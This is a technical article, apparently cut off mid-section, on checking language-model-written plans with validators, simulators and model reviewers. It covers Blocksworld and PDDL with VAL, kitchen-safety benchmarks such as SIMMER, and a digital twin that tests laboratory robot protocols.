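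Recent models still do worse on longer runs. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each mechanical stage must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (run in the coding program Claude Code) scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage scenes as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra dropped the least when run in OpenAI's coding program, Codex CLI.

It is hard to tell whether the failure rate stays constant during such tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the rate is constant when task length is measured by the time a person would need. Each model would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord has since withdrawn the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a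 Task Goes On*, because models succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant rate predicts.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate per step fall over a run, even if models do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose that a model fails at 10% of the steps in half of its tasks and at 0.1% in the other half. The failure rate over all tasks is about 5% at the first step. After 50 steps, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, and the rate among the tasks still running is about 0.15%, although it has not changed within any task. To find out whether a model becomes more reliable within a task, researchers have to run the same task many times and record where each run fails.

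## Block-stacking and household plans checked action by action

A plan validator is a program that checks a plan against rules before any executor runs it. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the standard validator, *VAL*, which they wrote to check several thousand plans from programs competing in an international planning contest.

VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. It then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. A plan is executable if every action's preconditions are met, and valid if it also reaches the goal.

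VAL reads problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers proposed as a common standard in 1998. The core of PDDL describes actions the same way Fikes and colleagues did for their box-pushing robot in 1972. Each problem has a domain file that defines the actions and a problem file that lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. Any fact not listed as true at the start counts as false.

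The usual test problem is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) uses a version with four actions. In PDDL, lifting a block off the table looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (ontable ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (ontable ?b))))
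```

The question mark marks a variable, so one definition covers every block. A block is clear if nothing stands on it and the hand is not holding it. In words, the four actions are:

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | X in hand |
| Put down X | X in hand | X on table, hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | X in hand, Y clear | X on Y, Y not clear, hand empty |
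| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | X in hand, Y clear |

### Failing at step 5, wrong at step 3

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model writes the faulty plan below.

| Step | Faulty plan | State afterwards | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C in hand, A and B on table | Unstack C from A |
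| 2 | Put down C | All three on table | Put down C |
| 3 | Pick up A | A in hand, B and C on table | Pick up B |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A on B, C on table | Stack B on C |
| 5 | Pick up B | None: B is not clear | Pick up A |
| 6 | | | Stack A on B |

VAL stops at step 5 because A is on B. Steps 3 and 4 break no rule, but the mistake is at step 3, where the plan picks up A before putting B on C. Planning textbooks call this problem the Sussman anomaly. A planner that works on the two parts of the goal separately, starting with A on B, has to undo that part to put B on C.

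One way to locate the mistake is to calculate, after each step, the fewest actions still needed to reach the goal. The number is six at the start, then five, four, five and six, so it first rises at step 3. This requires a planner, a program that searches for plans, whereas VAL only goes through the given plan once. Whether step 3 is a mistake also depends on whether detours matter, since taking A back off B and starting over gives a valid plan with ten actions.

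If the model had stopped after step 4, every action would have passed, but VAL would have rejected the plan at the goal test because B would not have been on C.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. It can also give advice, which here would be to make B clear before step 5. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has a long precondition and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. The advice identifies the missing condition but generally doesn't specify which action should bring it about. Howey and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, working out a full repair is as hard as planning from scratch.

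In the block example, a program that followed such advice literally would insert "unstack A from B" to clear B and "put down A" to free the hand. Step 5 would then work, but the plan would still contain the detour that caused the failure. A would no longer be on B, and the plan would need three more actions to reach the goal.

Repairs of this kind work better for household plans that are missing an enabling action. *GAVEL* (2026) simulates a robot's plan up to the first violation and derives the repair from the action definitions. If the robot is too far from an object to grasp it, *GAVEL* adds a navigation step. If the object is in a closed container, it adds steps to go to the container and open it. *GAVEL* sends violations it can't repair this way back to the language model. Because one edit can make another part of the plan worse, it keeps the best version found so far.

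VAL can also check a condition that must hold throughout an action, such as a battery staying above its minimum charge. Howey and colleagues needed such checks to plan the operations of the Mars lander Beagle 2. One of their sample conditions, t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3, shows how testing only the beginning and end of an action can miss a violation. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1, so VAL has to find the points where such an expression crosses zero.

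### How far models' plans get

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, used VAL to check plans that models wrote between March and July 2025. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan were executable, while a conventional planner's solutions had 8.4 actions. Success in Blocksworld ranged from 1% for Llama 3.2 (3B) to 94% for OpenAI's o4-mini. In more than half of the weaker models' plans, the first action was impossible.

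The rest of a plan can still be useful when an early action fails. In one example, a Qwen model began by unstacking A from C, although A was not on C. The plan was correct after Armony and colleagues swapped the names A and B throughout and removed two unnecessary actions. A report that step 1 failed would not have revealed the swapped names or the unnecessary actions.

Executable plans also often missed the goal. Armony and colleagues found that in 34% of the combinations of model, prompt and domain they tested, fewer than half of the executable plans reached the goal.

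In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden PDDL description. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. The best result was 40% when models acted step by step.

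The step-by-step version should be no harder, because a model can write the whole plan first and then carry it out. But the executor returned only an acknowledgement after each action, and the models seldom used the separate command for inspecting the state. Any action with an unmet precondition ended the run, and most failed runs ended this way. A closed loop helps little if the model does not inspect the state. The models also recognized fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks, so a repair loop needs a limit on attempts.

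Invalid plans are less common with some newer models. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan after one repair, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. But a search-based planner did 9.8 points better even on tasks where the models' plans had always passed validation. Some valid plans contained extra or misordered actions that changed the state, which checking preconditions alone does not rule out.

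### Correcting the first impossible action

A validator can also help a model make fewer errors in later plans. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had models solve practice problems and used the models' errors to extend the prompt. The model writes its plan as if it were a program's output, including answers to questions such as which actions are possible in a given state. A simulator then runs the actions and stops at the first impossible one. It works out which actions were possible in that state, and the system adds the question and correct answer to the prompt.

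The simulator ignores everything after the first impossible action because the state from then on is undefined, and a later error may only be a consequence of the first. After 60 practice problems, the prompt no longer changes, and the model plans without help from the simulator.

In Kumar and Cohen's version of Blocksworld, a single action moves a block from one place to another. The faulty plan above becomes "move C to the table, move A onto B, move B onto C", and the third move is impossible. The correction would list the three moves possible at that point: A to the table, A onto C, and C onto A. This shows the model that B cannot move while A is on it, but not that moving A onto B was premature.

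For their four other domains, Kumar and Cohen also corrected the first possible action that was not on any shortest route to the goal. In Blocksworld, this correction would have flagged the move of A onto B. They did not use it in that domain because preliminary runs with both kinds of correction did not produce reliable learning. However, the Blocksworld prompt already described a strategy of building towers from the bottom up, which the faulty plan violates.

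The table gives DeepSeek V3's results on 100 new problems per domain. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked places, and "Sokoban rooms" uses its layouts without the boxes.

| Domain | All actions possible, before → after | Goal reached, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, two rooms | 40% → 89% | 33% → 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 20% → 40% | 16% → 21% |
| Sokoban rooms | 21% → 63% | 17% → 49% |
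| Sokoban with one box | 19% → 46% | 13% → 20% |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 50% → 68% | 48% → 66% |

In Blocksworld, nearly every plan without an impossible action also reached the goal, but in Sokoban with a box, more than half of such plans failed to reach it. Pushing a box into a corner is allowed but irreversible, and an example showing which pushes are possible contains no warning about this.

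The corrections reduce errors, but about a third of the Blocksworld plans still contained an impossible action, so a checker is still needed. Kumar and Cohen also let the model rewrite a plan once after an exact error message. This brought success in Blocksworld to 51%, so one round of repair helped less than the 60 practice problems.

They tested the choice to correct the first error with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the maze. Correcting the first error led to 57% success, correcting all errors to 56%, and correcting only the last to 46%. The first two figures are too close to distinguish with 100 problems. In a separate comparison in the same maze, corrections from an exact simulator led to 55% success, and corrections from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, led to 35%. Deliberately corrupting half of the exact corrections also led to 35%. The runs with Sonnet's corrections still used the simulator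 to find the error.

### Reviewing plans with temporal logic

*VerifyLLM*, from July 2025, needs no table of preconditions and effects. It has a language model translate the task into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and then review the plan. The formula describes the user's instruction, not the plan. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the paper gives

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

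F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires all three actions but allows them in any order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. Temporal logic can express order. For example, (¬serve) U add_tea means that nothing is served until the tea has been added.

No program tests the plan against the formula either. A software library checks that the formula is well formed, and the names of its actions and conditions go into the reviewing model's prompt. The model looks at each action together with its neighbors and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to insert a missing prerequisite. The translation into a formula contributed little, since without it the average rose only from 9.47 to 9.80 ordering errors per plan.

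These figures depend on how *VerifyLLM* counts ordering errors. It compares the plan with a reference plan position by position, counts every mismatch, and adds one for each action beyond the reference's length.

| Plan | Ordering errors counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare cup, heat water, add tea, pour water, serve | 2 | Tea served |
| Check timer, then the whole reference plan | 6 | Tea served |
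| Heat water, prepare cup, add tea, pour water | 0 | Tea never served |

A plan can therefore work despite a high count or fail despite a count of zero. In the block example, the comparison would be better than VAL at finding the mistake, because the first mismatch is at step 3. This works because the problem has only one shortest plan and that plan is already known.

The paper compares *VerifyLLM* with three simpler ways of having a model revise plans. By its count, all three made the order worse.

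| Plans | Ordering errors | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B), unrevised | 16.48 | 9.14 |
| Revised by comparing adjacent actions | 19.04 | 11.40 |
| Revised with step-by-step reasoning | 16.80 | 9.35 |
| Revised with a window of several actions | 22.84 | 13.47 |
| *VerifyLLM* with Llama 3.2 (1B) | 15.12 | 9.13 |
| *VerifyLLM* with Claude | 9.47 | 8.32 |

The three simpler methods also added actions, and each added action shifts every later one out of position, so part of the apparent damage to the order may only reflect harmless extra length. The comparison also favors *VerifyLLM* with Claude, because the simpler methods all used the small Llama model. With Llama, *VerifyLLM* reduced the count by only 8%, and the number of missing actions rose from 10.28 to 11.18. Most of the improvement seems to come from the stronger reviewer.

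### Model review of household plans

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors a reviewing model finds in action sequences from TEACh, a dataset of people carrying out household tasks in a simulated home. These people had picked up irrelevant objects, repeated actions and left tasks unfinished. One model, the judge, marked actions to remove and described missing ones. A second model revised the sequence, and the judge reviewed it again, for up to five rounds.

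The researchers labeled 1,408 actions from 100 episodes by hand. Recall is the share of labeled errors that the judge found, and precision is the share of its objections that were correct. The right-hand column shows results after repeated rounds in which the same model acted as judge and reviser.

| Judge | One pass: recall / precision | Repeated rounds: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80% / 93% | 88% / 90% |
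| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% / 100% | 68% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% / 90% | 89% / 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% / 85% | 75% / 89% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% / 71% | |

The study's headline figures of up to 90% recall and 100% precision come from different judges. The judge with 90% recall was o4-mini, paired with DeepSeek-R1 as reviser, and its precision was 80%. Even a judge with 89% recall would miss at least one error in about 30% of plans that contain three, assuming it finds each error independently.

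Sixty-two percent of the sequences were final after the first round, 89% after the second and 96.5% after the third. But the process also ends when the judge overlooks an error, so fast convergence is weak evidence that the plans are correct.

The judges tended to miss problems involving actions far apart in the plan, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also flagged correct actions as errors. In a sequence for setting the dinner table, a judge marked a second "pick up plate" for deletion as a repetition, although it referred to a second plate. A validator with a separate name for each plate would have distinguished them.

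Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve subjective judgment, and the judges worked without a simulator. The results measure how well the models agreed with human annotators and don't show how many revised plans would run. That may be enough for the study's purpose, which is to clean up examples for training robots.

### The price of an exact check

VAL checks a plan only against the PDDL files it is given, so a plan can pass every test and still ruin a meal through an effect that nobody wrote down. Writing the domain file takes the most work. Errors in VAL itself are a smaller worry, and researchers have since built validators and proved them correct with a theorem prover.

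Language models do not reliably write a correct PDDL description in one attempt. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared generated descriptions of a simulated household with the correct one. On a scale that combines precision and recall, GPT-4o scored 71 out of 100 and Claude 3.7 scored 76, but a planner using their descriptions completed none of the tasks. A single wrong precondition can block every route to the goal. Claude 3.7 did better when it planned directly, without PDDL, completing 37% of the tasks.

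Their own system tries actions, guesses why some fail and revises the description. It scored 91 and completed 74% of the tasks. Learning from failure suits a simulator better than a real kitchen, where some failed attempts would break things.

A validator also needs the initial state, which is not fully known when a robot is in an unfamiliar home. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the check into two stages in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*. Before the robot moves, their system, VeBot, checks requirements that do not depend on the surroundings, such as starting the mapping software before the first navigation command. It then checks and runs the program one segment at a time. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot goes to the nearest reachable point on the map, looks around and resumes the check.

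When allowed up to five repairs, VeBot succeeded in more than 88% of 35 simulated tasks with each of five models, while the other methods stayed below 60%. On a real robot, it succeeded in 80% to 93% of 15 tasks. The drawback is that an error late in the program may be found only after the robot has carried out the earlier segments.

Another objection to exact validation is that anyone who has a correct PDDL description can give it to a planner and may not need a language model to write the plan. When Armony and colleagues passed the models' failed Blocksworld plans to a planner, it completed every one. The objection is strong for Blocksworld, but weaker where search takes too long or the goal is hard to formalize. Howey and colleagues built VAL's advice partly for human planners whose goals were political, ambiguous or likely to change. A language model can propose a plan for such a goal,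 and VAL can still check whether the plan's actions are possible.

Model review makes most sense where no domain description exists and a missed error would do little harm. It can also improve an existing description. If a model flags that a plan pours tea without adding any, a person can judge whether that is right and, if so, add the missing precondition to the domain file. VAL will then apply it to every plan.

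## Kitchen plans that run to the end and still fail

The benchmark *SIMMER*, published in June 2026, measures how often language models write kitchen plans that run without an error but end in an unsafe meal or kitchen. It uses recipes from the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables and gives each model 100 cooking tasks, which average 26.6 actions. The simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects. GPT-5.4 drafted most of their definitions, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

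The executor goes through the plan action by action, recording each unmet precondition as an immediate failure and updating the state. The state includes facts that many household simulators leave out, such as whether a cutting board is contaminated. After the last action, the executor checks the final state for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on, and counts anything it finds as a latent failure.

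### From the chicken to the salad

In *SIMMER*, raw meat and unwashed vegetables contaminate any surface they touch, and that surface contaminates the next food placed on it. Contamination counts as a failure if the plan serves the food without cooking it afterwards. For example, a plan fails if the robot cuts raw chicken and then salad on the same unwashed board and serves the salad uncooked.

| Step | Action | Board | Chicken | Vegetables |
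|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slice raw chicken on the board | Contaminated | Raw | Clean |
| 2 | Cook the chicken | Contaminated | Safe | Clean |
| 3 | Slice vegetables on the board | Contaminated | Safe | Contaminated |
| 4 | Put vegetables in a bowl | Contaminated | Safe | Contaminated |
| 5 | Serve | Contaminated | Safe | Contaminated |

Every action is allowed. To slice the vegetables, the robot needs them on the board and a knife in its hand, and both conditions are met at step 3. Contamination is an effect of step 1, but no later action has a precondition that depends on it.

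The same five actions make a safe meal in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, because the vegetables leave the board before the raw chicken reaches it. Washing the board would also work, but only before step 3, and the robot would first have to turn on the water and pick up the board.

Human cooks make the same mistake. *Washing Raw Poultry* (2019), a press release from the US Department of Agriculture, recommends preparing salads before handling raw meat. In the study it describes, bacteria from raw poultry reached the salad lettuce of 26% of the participants who washed the poultry and 31% of those who did not. The department attributed the 31% mainly to poor handwashing and contaminated sinks and utensils. A robot that used a separate board for meat could therefore still spread bacteria with its hands.

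Contamination is hard to observe because it depends on what has touched what. In *HygieneRoboBench*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a robot whose left gripper touches a contaminated tray and then a spoon. The spoon stays contaminated even after the robot washes both grippers. Their software replays the whole log of contacts and washes to find the current state. They also built pairs of tasks in which the kitchen looks the same but the contact history differs in a way that matters to the plan. Of 1,699 plans that were safe and had the lowest possible cost under one history, none was both safe and lowest-cost under the other.

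A check of the final state can also miss a failure. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes the plate afterwards, so that the plate is clean at the end. *SIMMER*'s audit would still catch contaminated food in such a case, because the food stays marked as contaminated, but it would miss a stove that burned unattended for an hour before the robot switched it off.

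*SIMMER* classifies the contaminated salad as an irreversible failure. The salad itself can't be saved, but under the benchmark's rules the robot could still cook the vegetables, and a robot with more vegetables could start again.

Whether a failure is latent also depends on how the rules are written. If slicing vegetables had the precondition "board not contaminated", both the executor and an ordinary PDDL validator would report an immediate failure at step 3.

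### How many plans failed

The researchers ran the models in March 2026. The table shows, for each kind of failure, how many of each model's 100 plans had at least one.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |

The highest latent rate is 52% in the paper's text but 56% in its main table and abstract. Three open-weight models did worse overall, with failures in at least 99 of their 100 plans.

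Many of these plans would not finish on a robot that halts at an error. When an action breaks a precondition, *SIMMER*'s executor records the failure and applies the action's effect anyway. If the robot tries to grab an egg while holding a bowl, the run continues as if the grab had worked. This keeps one mistake from causing a failure at every later step, but the rest of the run may take place in a physically impossible state, so Kumar and Cohen ignored everything after the first impossible action.

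In the table, 26 of GPT-5.4's plans had no immediate failure, so a halting executor would have run them to the end, but 13 of them had a latent failure. Of the plans without an immediate failure, 17 of Gemini 3 Flash's 34 and 4 of Claude Opus 4.6's 15 had a latent one. A check of preconditions alone would therefore have accepted 13 unsafe plans from GPT-5.4 along with 13 clean ones.

GPT-5.4's high latent rate comes mostly from plans whose failures the robot could still undo. These make up 32 of its 56 plans with latent failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 had only one such plan. The most likely cause is an appliance left on, since that is the only clearly reversible problem in the published audit. The three models are close in irreversible failures, and 100 tasks are too few to rank them on this measure.

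Across all the models, the most common cause of latent failures was contamination spread by contact. The other causes were skipping steps that recipes rarely mention, such as washing food, and leaving tasks undone once the dish was ready.

### Why feedback misses latent failures

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 in a closed loop. In ReAct, a widely used method, the model reasons in writing, takes one action, sees the result and chooses the next. Inner Monologue is a similar method designed for robots. The failure counts in this table are averages per plan.

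| GPT-5.4's method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Clean plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Self-critique | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Counterfactual foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

ReAct nearly eliminated immediate failures but increased latent ones by more than three quarters. A robot that tries to pick up an egg while its hand is full gets an error, so it can put something down and try again. At step 3 of the chicken plan, it gets no error to prompt a change.

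That explains why latent failures did not decrease. The researchers attribute the increase to the extra actions that replanning adds, since each one could touch something or leave something on. About three quarters of the increase came from reversible failures, which suggests that GPT-5.4 left appliances on more often when it chose its actions one at a time.

A similar pattern appears in office software. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents answer retail questions by calling a series of software tools. The researchers sabotaged some of the tools so that they returned either an explicit error or a wrong value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. The agents were especially vulnerable to failures without an explicit error.

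Feedback could help if it included the relevant part of the state, such as contamination. *SIMMER*'s executor updates the contamination record at every step, so a checker could run the plan in simulation and return "vegetables contaminated at step 3" to the model before a robot moves. The model could then revise the plan as it would after any other reported error.

### Self-critique and foresight

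The last two rows of the table are open-loop methods. For self-critique, the model drafted a plan, then got it back with a checklist covering unmet preconditions, food safety, appliances and missing steps. It could correct the plan once.

In counterfactual foresight, the model is prompted to check each action before adding it to the plan. It works out where the robot is, what the robot is holding and which containers are open, then predicts what the action will change and whether it will create a hazard. If a check fails, the model revises the action. The model does all of this in its own reasoning, without a simulator.

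In GPT-5.4's ordinary plan for a task with bacon, bread and egg, the robot picked up the raw bacon at step 14 and the bread at step 46 without washing its hands in between. It also left the stove on. With foresight, the model made the same change in order that fixes the chicken salad plan. The robot handled the bread and cheese first, picked up the bacon at step 27 and switched off the stove at step 52.

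The researchers then tested the two parts of the foresight prompt separately:

| Part of the prompt | Immediate | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| State tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking what the robot holds and which doors are open did not reduce latent failures on its own. Combining this tracking with safety checks reduced them more than safety checks alone did, perhaps because a model can recognize an unsafe contact more easily when it tracks where everything is.

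Foresight's advantage over self-critique was smaller than it appears from the averages. Self-critique left fewer plans with latent failures than foresight did (14 against 17 for GPT-5.4, and 16 against 20 for Claude Opus 4.6), while foresight did better on immediate failures. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.01 failures per plan with self-critique, up from 2.47 without it. Foresight cut Gemini's average to 1.45, but the number of its plans with an immediate failure rose from 66 to 75.

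Some of the improvement may have little to do with predicting effects. The foresight prompt mentions using the same cutting board for raw protein and vegetables, touching ready-to-eat food with unwashed hands, and serving uncooked eggs. These are among the hazards that the audit scores, and the ordinary prompt mentions none of them. Showing GPT-5.4 a few examples of latent failures was enough to reduce such failures from 1.11 to 0.64 per plan.

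*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of naming hazards more directly, in 243 simulated household tasks. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 99% of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time, but only 37% of its plans avoided every hazard. Evidently, it could recognize the hazards but often failed to account for them in a long plan. Adding general safety guidelines to the prompt raised the share of hazard-free plans to 70% without reducing the number of tasks completed. The guidelines helped most of the open models much less.

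The models were also set to reason more with foresight than for the ordinary plans. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort instead of low, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with foresight. If the test with state tracking alone also ran at high effort, extra reasoning by itself did not reduce latent failures, but it may account for part of the drop in immediate ones.

*SIMMER*'s significance test gives smaller gains than its main table. The test puts the reduction in latent failures at 0.58 per plan, while the table implies 0.77. The smaller reduction is still unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for irreversible failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.35.

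Models can fail to foresee the results of their actions even when they have access to a real simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included pushing boxes and moving objects with a robot arm. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy than without it. Many seldom used it, and when they did, they often misread or misapplied the results. These were older models, but the finding favors having a checker simulate every plan over letting the model decide when to simulate.

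### Which rules the models knew

The most common immediate failures involved the robot's hands. The ordinary prompt includes the rule that the robot can hold only one object at a time, along with the preconditions and effects of every action, so the immediate failures can't be blamed on a hidden rule. The number of failures does depend on the counting method, because the researchers count an action with two unmet preconditions as two failures.

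The latent rates depend more on the researchers' judgment. In *SIMMER*, for example, eggs start out dirty, and if a robot cracks one without washing it, that counts as a latent failure. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *How We Store Our Eggs* advises against washing eggs at home, because producers have already washed them and the water can carry contamination through the pores in the shell. A plan that follows this advice would fail the audit. However, the models were given the label saying the eggs were dirty, so it was reasonable to infer that eggs in that kitchen should be washed.

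The published algorithm also lacks rules that would detect the paper's own example of a latent failure, a cake without baking powder. It requires the plan to end with a "serve" action, and its audit checks only for hazards, so a robot that served a slice of plain bread when asked for a grilled sandwich could pass. The 54% of GPT-5.4's plans counted as clean are therefore plans with no detected fault, and the share that would produce the right dish may be lower.

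This gap matters for judging foresight, because safety prompts can make models complete fewer tasks. Lu and colleagues found that asking models to list the risks before acting improved safety by 9.3% on average and lowered task success by 9.4%. In Farag and colleagues' tests, a round of self-critique raised the share of GPT-5-mini's plans without hazards from 61% to 70%, but the share that completed the task fell from 80% to 61%, and fewer plans were both safe and successful. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, self-critique lowered task success only slightly and raised the share that were both from 54% to 64%. *SIMMER*'s figures can't show whether foresight led to more or fewer plans that were both safe and successful.

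### Giving the rules to a solver

Chen and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, giving them every rule for contact and cleaning and the history of what had touched what. For each of 624 household tasks, the models had to finish the task safely or recognize that it was impossible. Success ranged from 47% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 91% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 79%. The tasks differ too much from *SIMMER*'s for these figures to measure progress since March, but the results show that models still break hygiene rules they have been given. In one task, DeepSeek's model put away the leftovers as asked but picked up a food container with a gripper that had touched peanut residue on a shared handle.

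The researchers also built a system in which GPT-5.6 Sol only translates the request into a formal goal. Ordinary software then replays the contact history, and a constraint solver searches for a plan that obeys every rule. This system succeeded on 94% of the tasks and never returned an invalid plan, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol returned 108 when it planned by itself. When the system failed, it either found no plan or wrongly declared the task impossible, which is safer in a kitchen than returning an invalid plan. But the solver and the evaluation use the same rules, so the result does not show how well those rules describe real bacteria or allergens.

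In *SIMMER*, LLM+P, which also combines a language model with a formal planner, failed on all 100 tasks. *SIMMER* attributes the failures to LLM+P's PDDL translation, which could not capture the implicit constraints of cooking. The hygiene solver's success suggests that formal rules can express contamination well enough when people write them in advance. The language model in that system does not have to infer from a recipe that a cutting board can carry bacteria.

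## Laboratory robot protocols tested before they run

Robots at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, have used real chemicals to carry out a plan written by a language model. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that wrote and tested the plan. The model turns a request for an experiment into a list of robot commands, and a digital twin of the laboratory runs the list first. If the simulation finds an error, the model gets the error message and tries again. A person reads the final version before the real robots start.

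The main test case is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. A liquid handler, the Opentrons OT-2, pipettes the ingredients into a 96-well plastic plate. A sealer covers the plate, a thermocycler heats and cools it, and a peeler removes the seal. A plate reader then measures the light from a dye that shows how much DNA there is. A robot arm carries the plate between machines.

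### From a request to robot commands

PRISM writes a plan in two stages. In the first, several agents describe the experiment in plain English. Each agent is the same language model with different instructions. One searches the web for the manufacturer's procedure, another turns it into numbered steps, a third criticizes the steps and a fourth corrects them. A typical step transfers 5 microliters of a reagent from one named well to another, mixes three times and discards the pipette tip.

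Hsu and colleagues also gave the whole job to one model in a single prompt, to test whether dividing the work helps. They tried both arrangements with a detailed prompt, which specifies volumes and wells, and with an open-ended prompt, which leaves most of those details to the model. The table shows F1 scores, which fall with every missing or unwanted item and equal 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Detailed prompt: several agents / one | Open-ended prompt: several agents / one |
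|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.67 |

The answer key was GPT-5's own protocol, which several agents wrote from the detailed prompt and a biologist approved. GPT-5's first score of 1.00 therefore comes from comparing a protocol with itself, and the other scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5. All the other models also lost points for formatting in every setup because their steps did not follow the required wording, an error that would not necessarily ruin an experiment.

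The researchers conclude that several agents are more accurate than one. But with the detailed prompt, a single agent did at least as well for every model. With the open-ended prompt, using several agents helped GPT-5 and the Claude models but hurt the Gemini models. The better evidence for their conclusion comes from Cell Painting, a longer procedure for staining cells, where single agents often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while several agents produced a consistent protocol. The paper gives no scores for this comparison.

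In the second stage, a model translates the English steps into commands for the arm and the machines. "Seal the plate" becomes three commands: move the plate to an exchange station, move it to the sealer, and seal it. The plate stops at the station because each machine takes it in one of two orientations, wide or narrow, and the arm can switch between them only by putting the plate down there and picking it up again.

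MADSci, the laboratory's scheduling software, checks that each command names an existing machine and an action that the machine can perform, with the right arguments. This is mostly a syntax check, so a command to put a plate into a closed thermocycler passes it.

### The simulated laboratory

The digital twin runs in Omniverse, Nvidia's 3D simulation platform. Hsu and colleagues added joints to the machines' design files so that parts could move, and collision surfaces so that the software could detect contact. They then measured the real room and arranged the simulated machines to match it.

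The real and simulated laboratories both run MADSci, and only the modules that pass its commands to the machines differ. This avoids a weakness of rehearsing shell commands by hand, where a command can work in one program and fail in another.

The simulation reports any unintended contact between objects, but ignores intended contact, such as the gripper touching the plate it is picking up. It also checks whether a plate is where the arm will reach for it, whether the arm is holding a plate when it is supposed to put one down, and whether the arm can reach the requested position. When the simulation finds an error, MADSci stops the run, as it would in the real laboratory.

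The arm moves only between positions that the researchers defined in advance, so they did not need to place the simulated machines very precisely. The twin can show a plate hitting a closed lid, but it would probably be a poor test of whether the arm clears an obstacle by a few millimeters.

One error message sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained the full sixth command, the text "Collision between microplate and bio_biometra3_96" (the thermocycler's name), and a request for a corrected file. The message identified the two objects but not the cause, so the model had to infer that the lid was closed.

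### A lid that was still closed

The correct PCR protocol has 18 steps. The conditions in the right-hand column come from the prompt, which described every machine to the models. Every move also requires a plate at the starting point.

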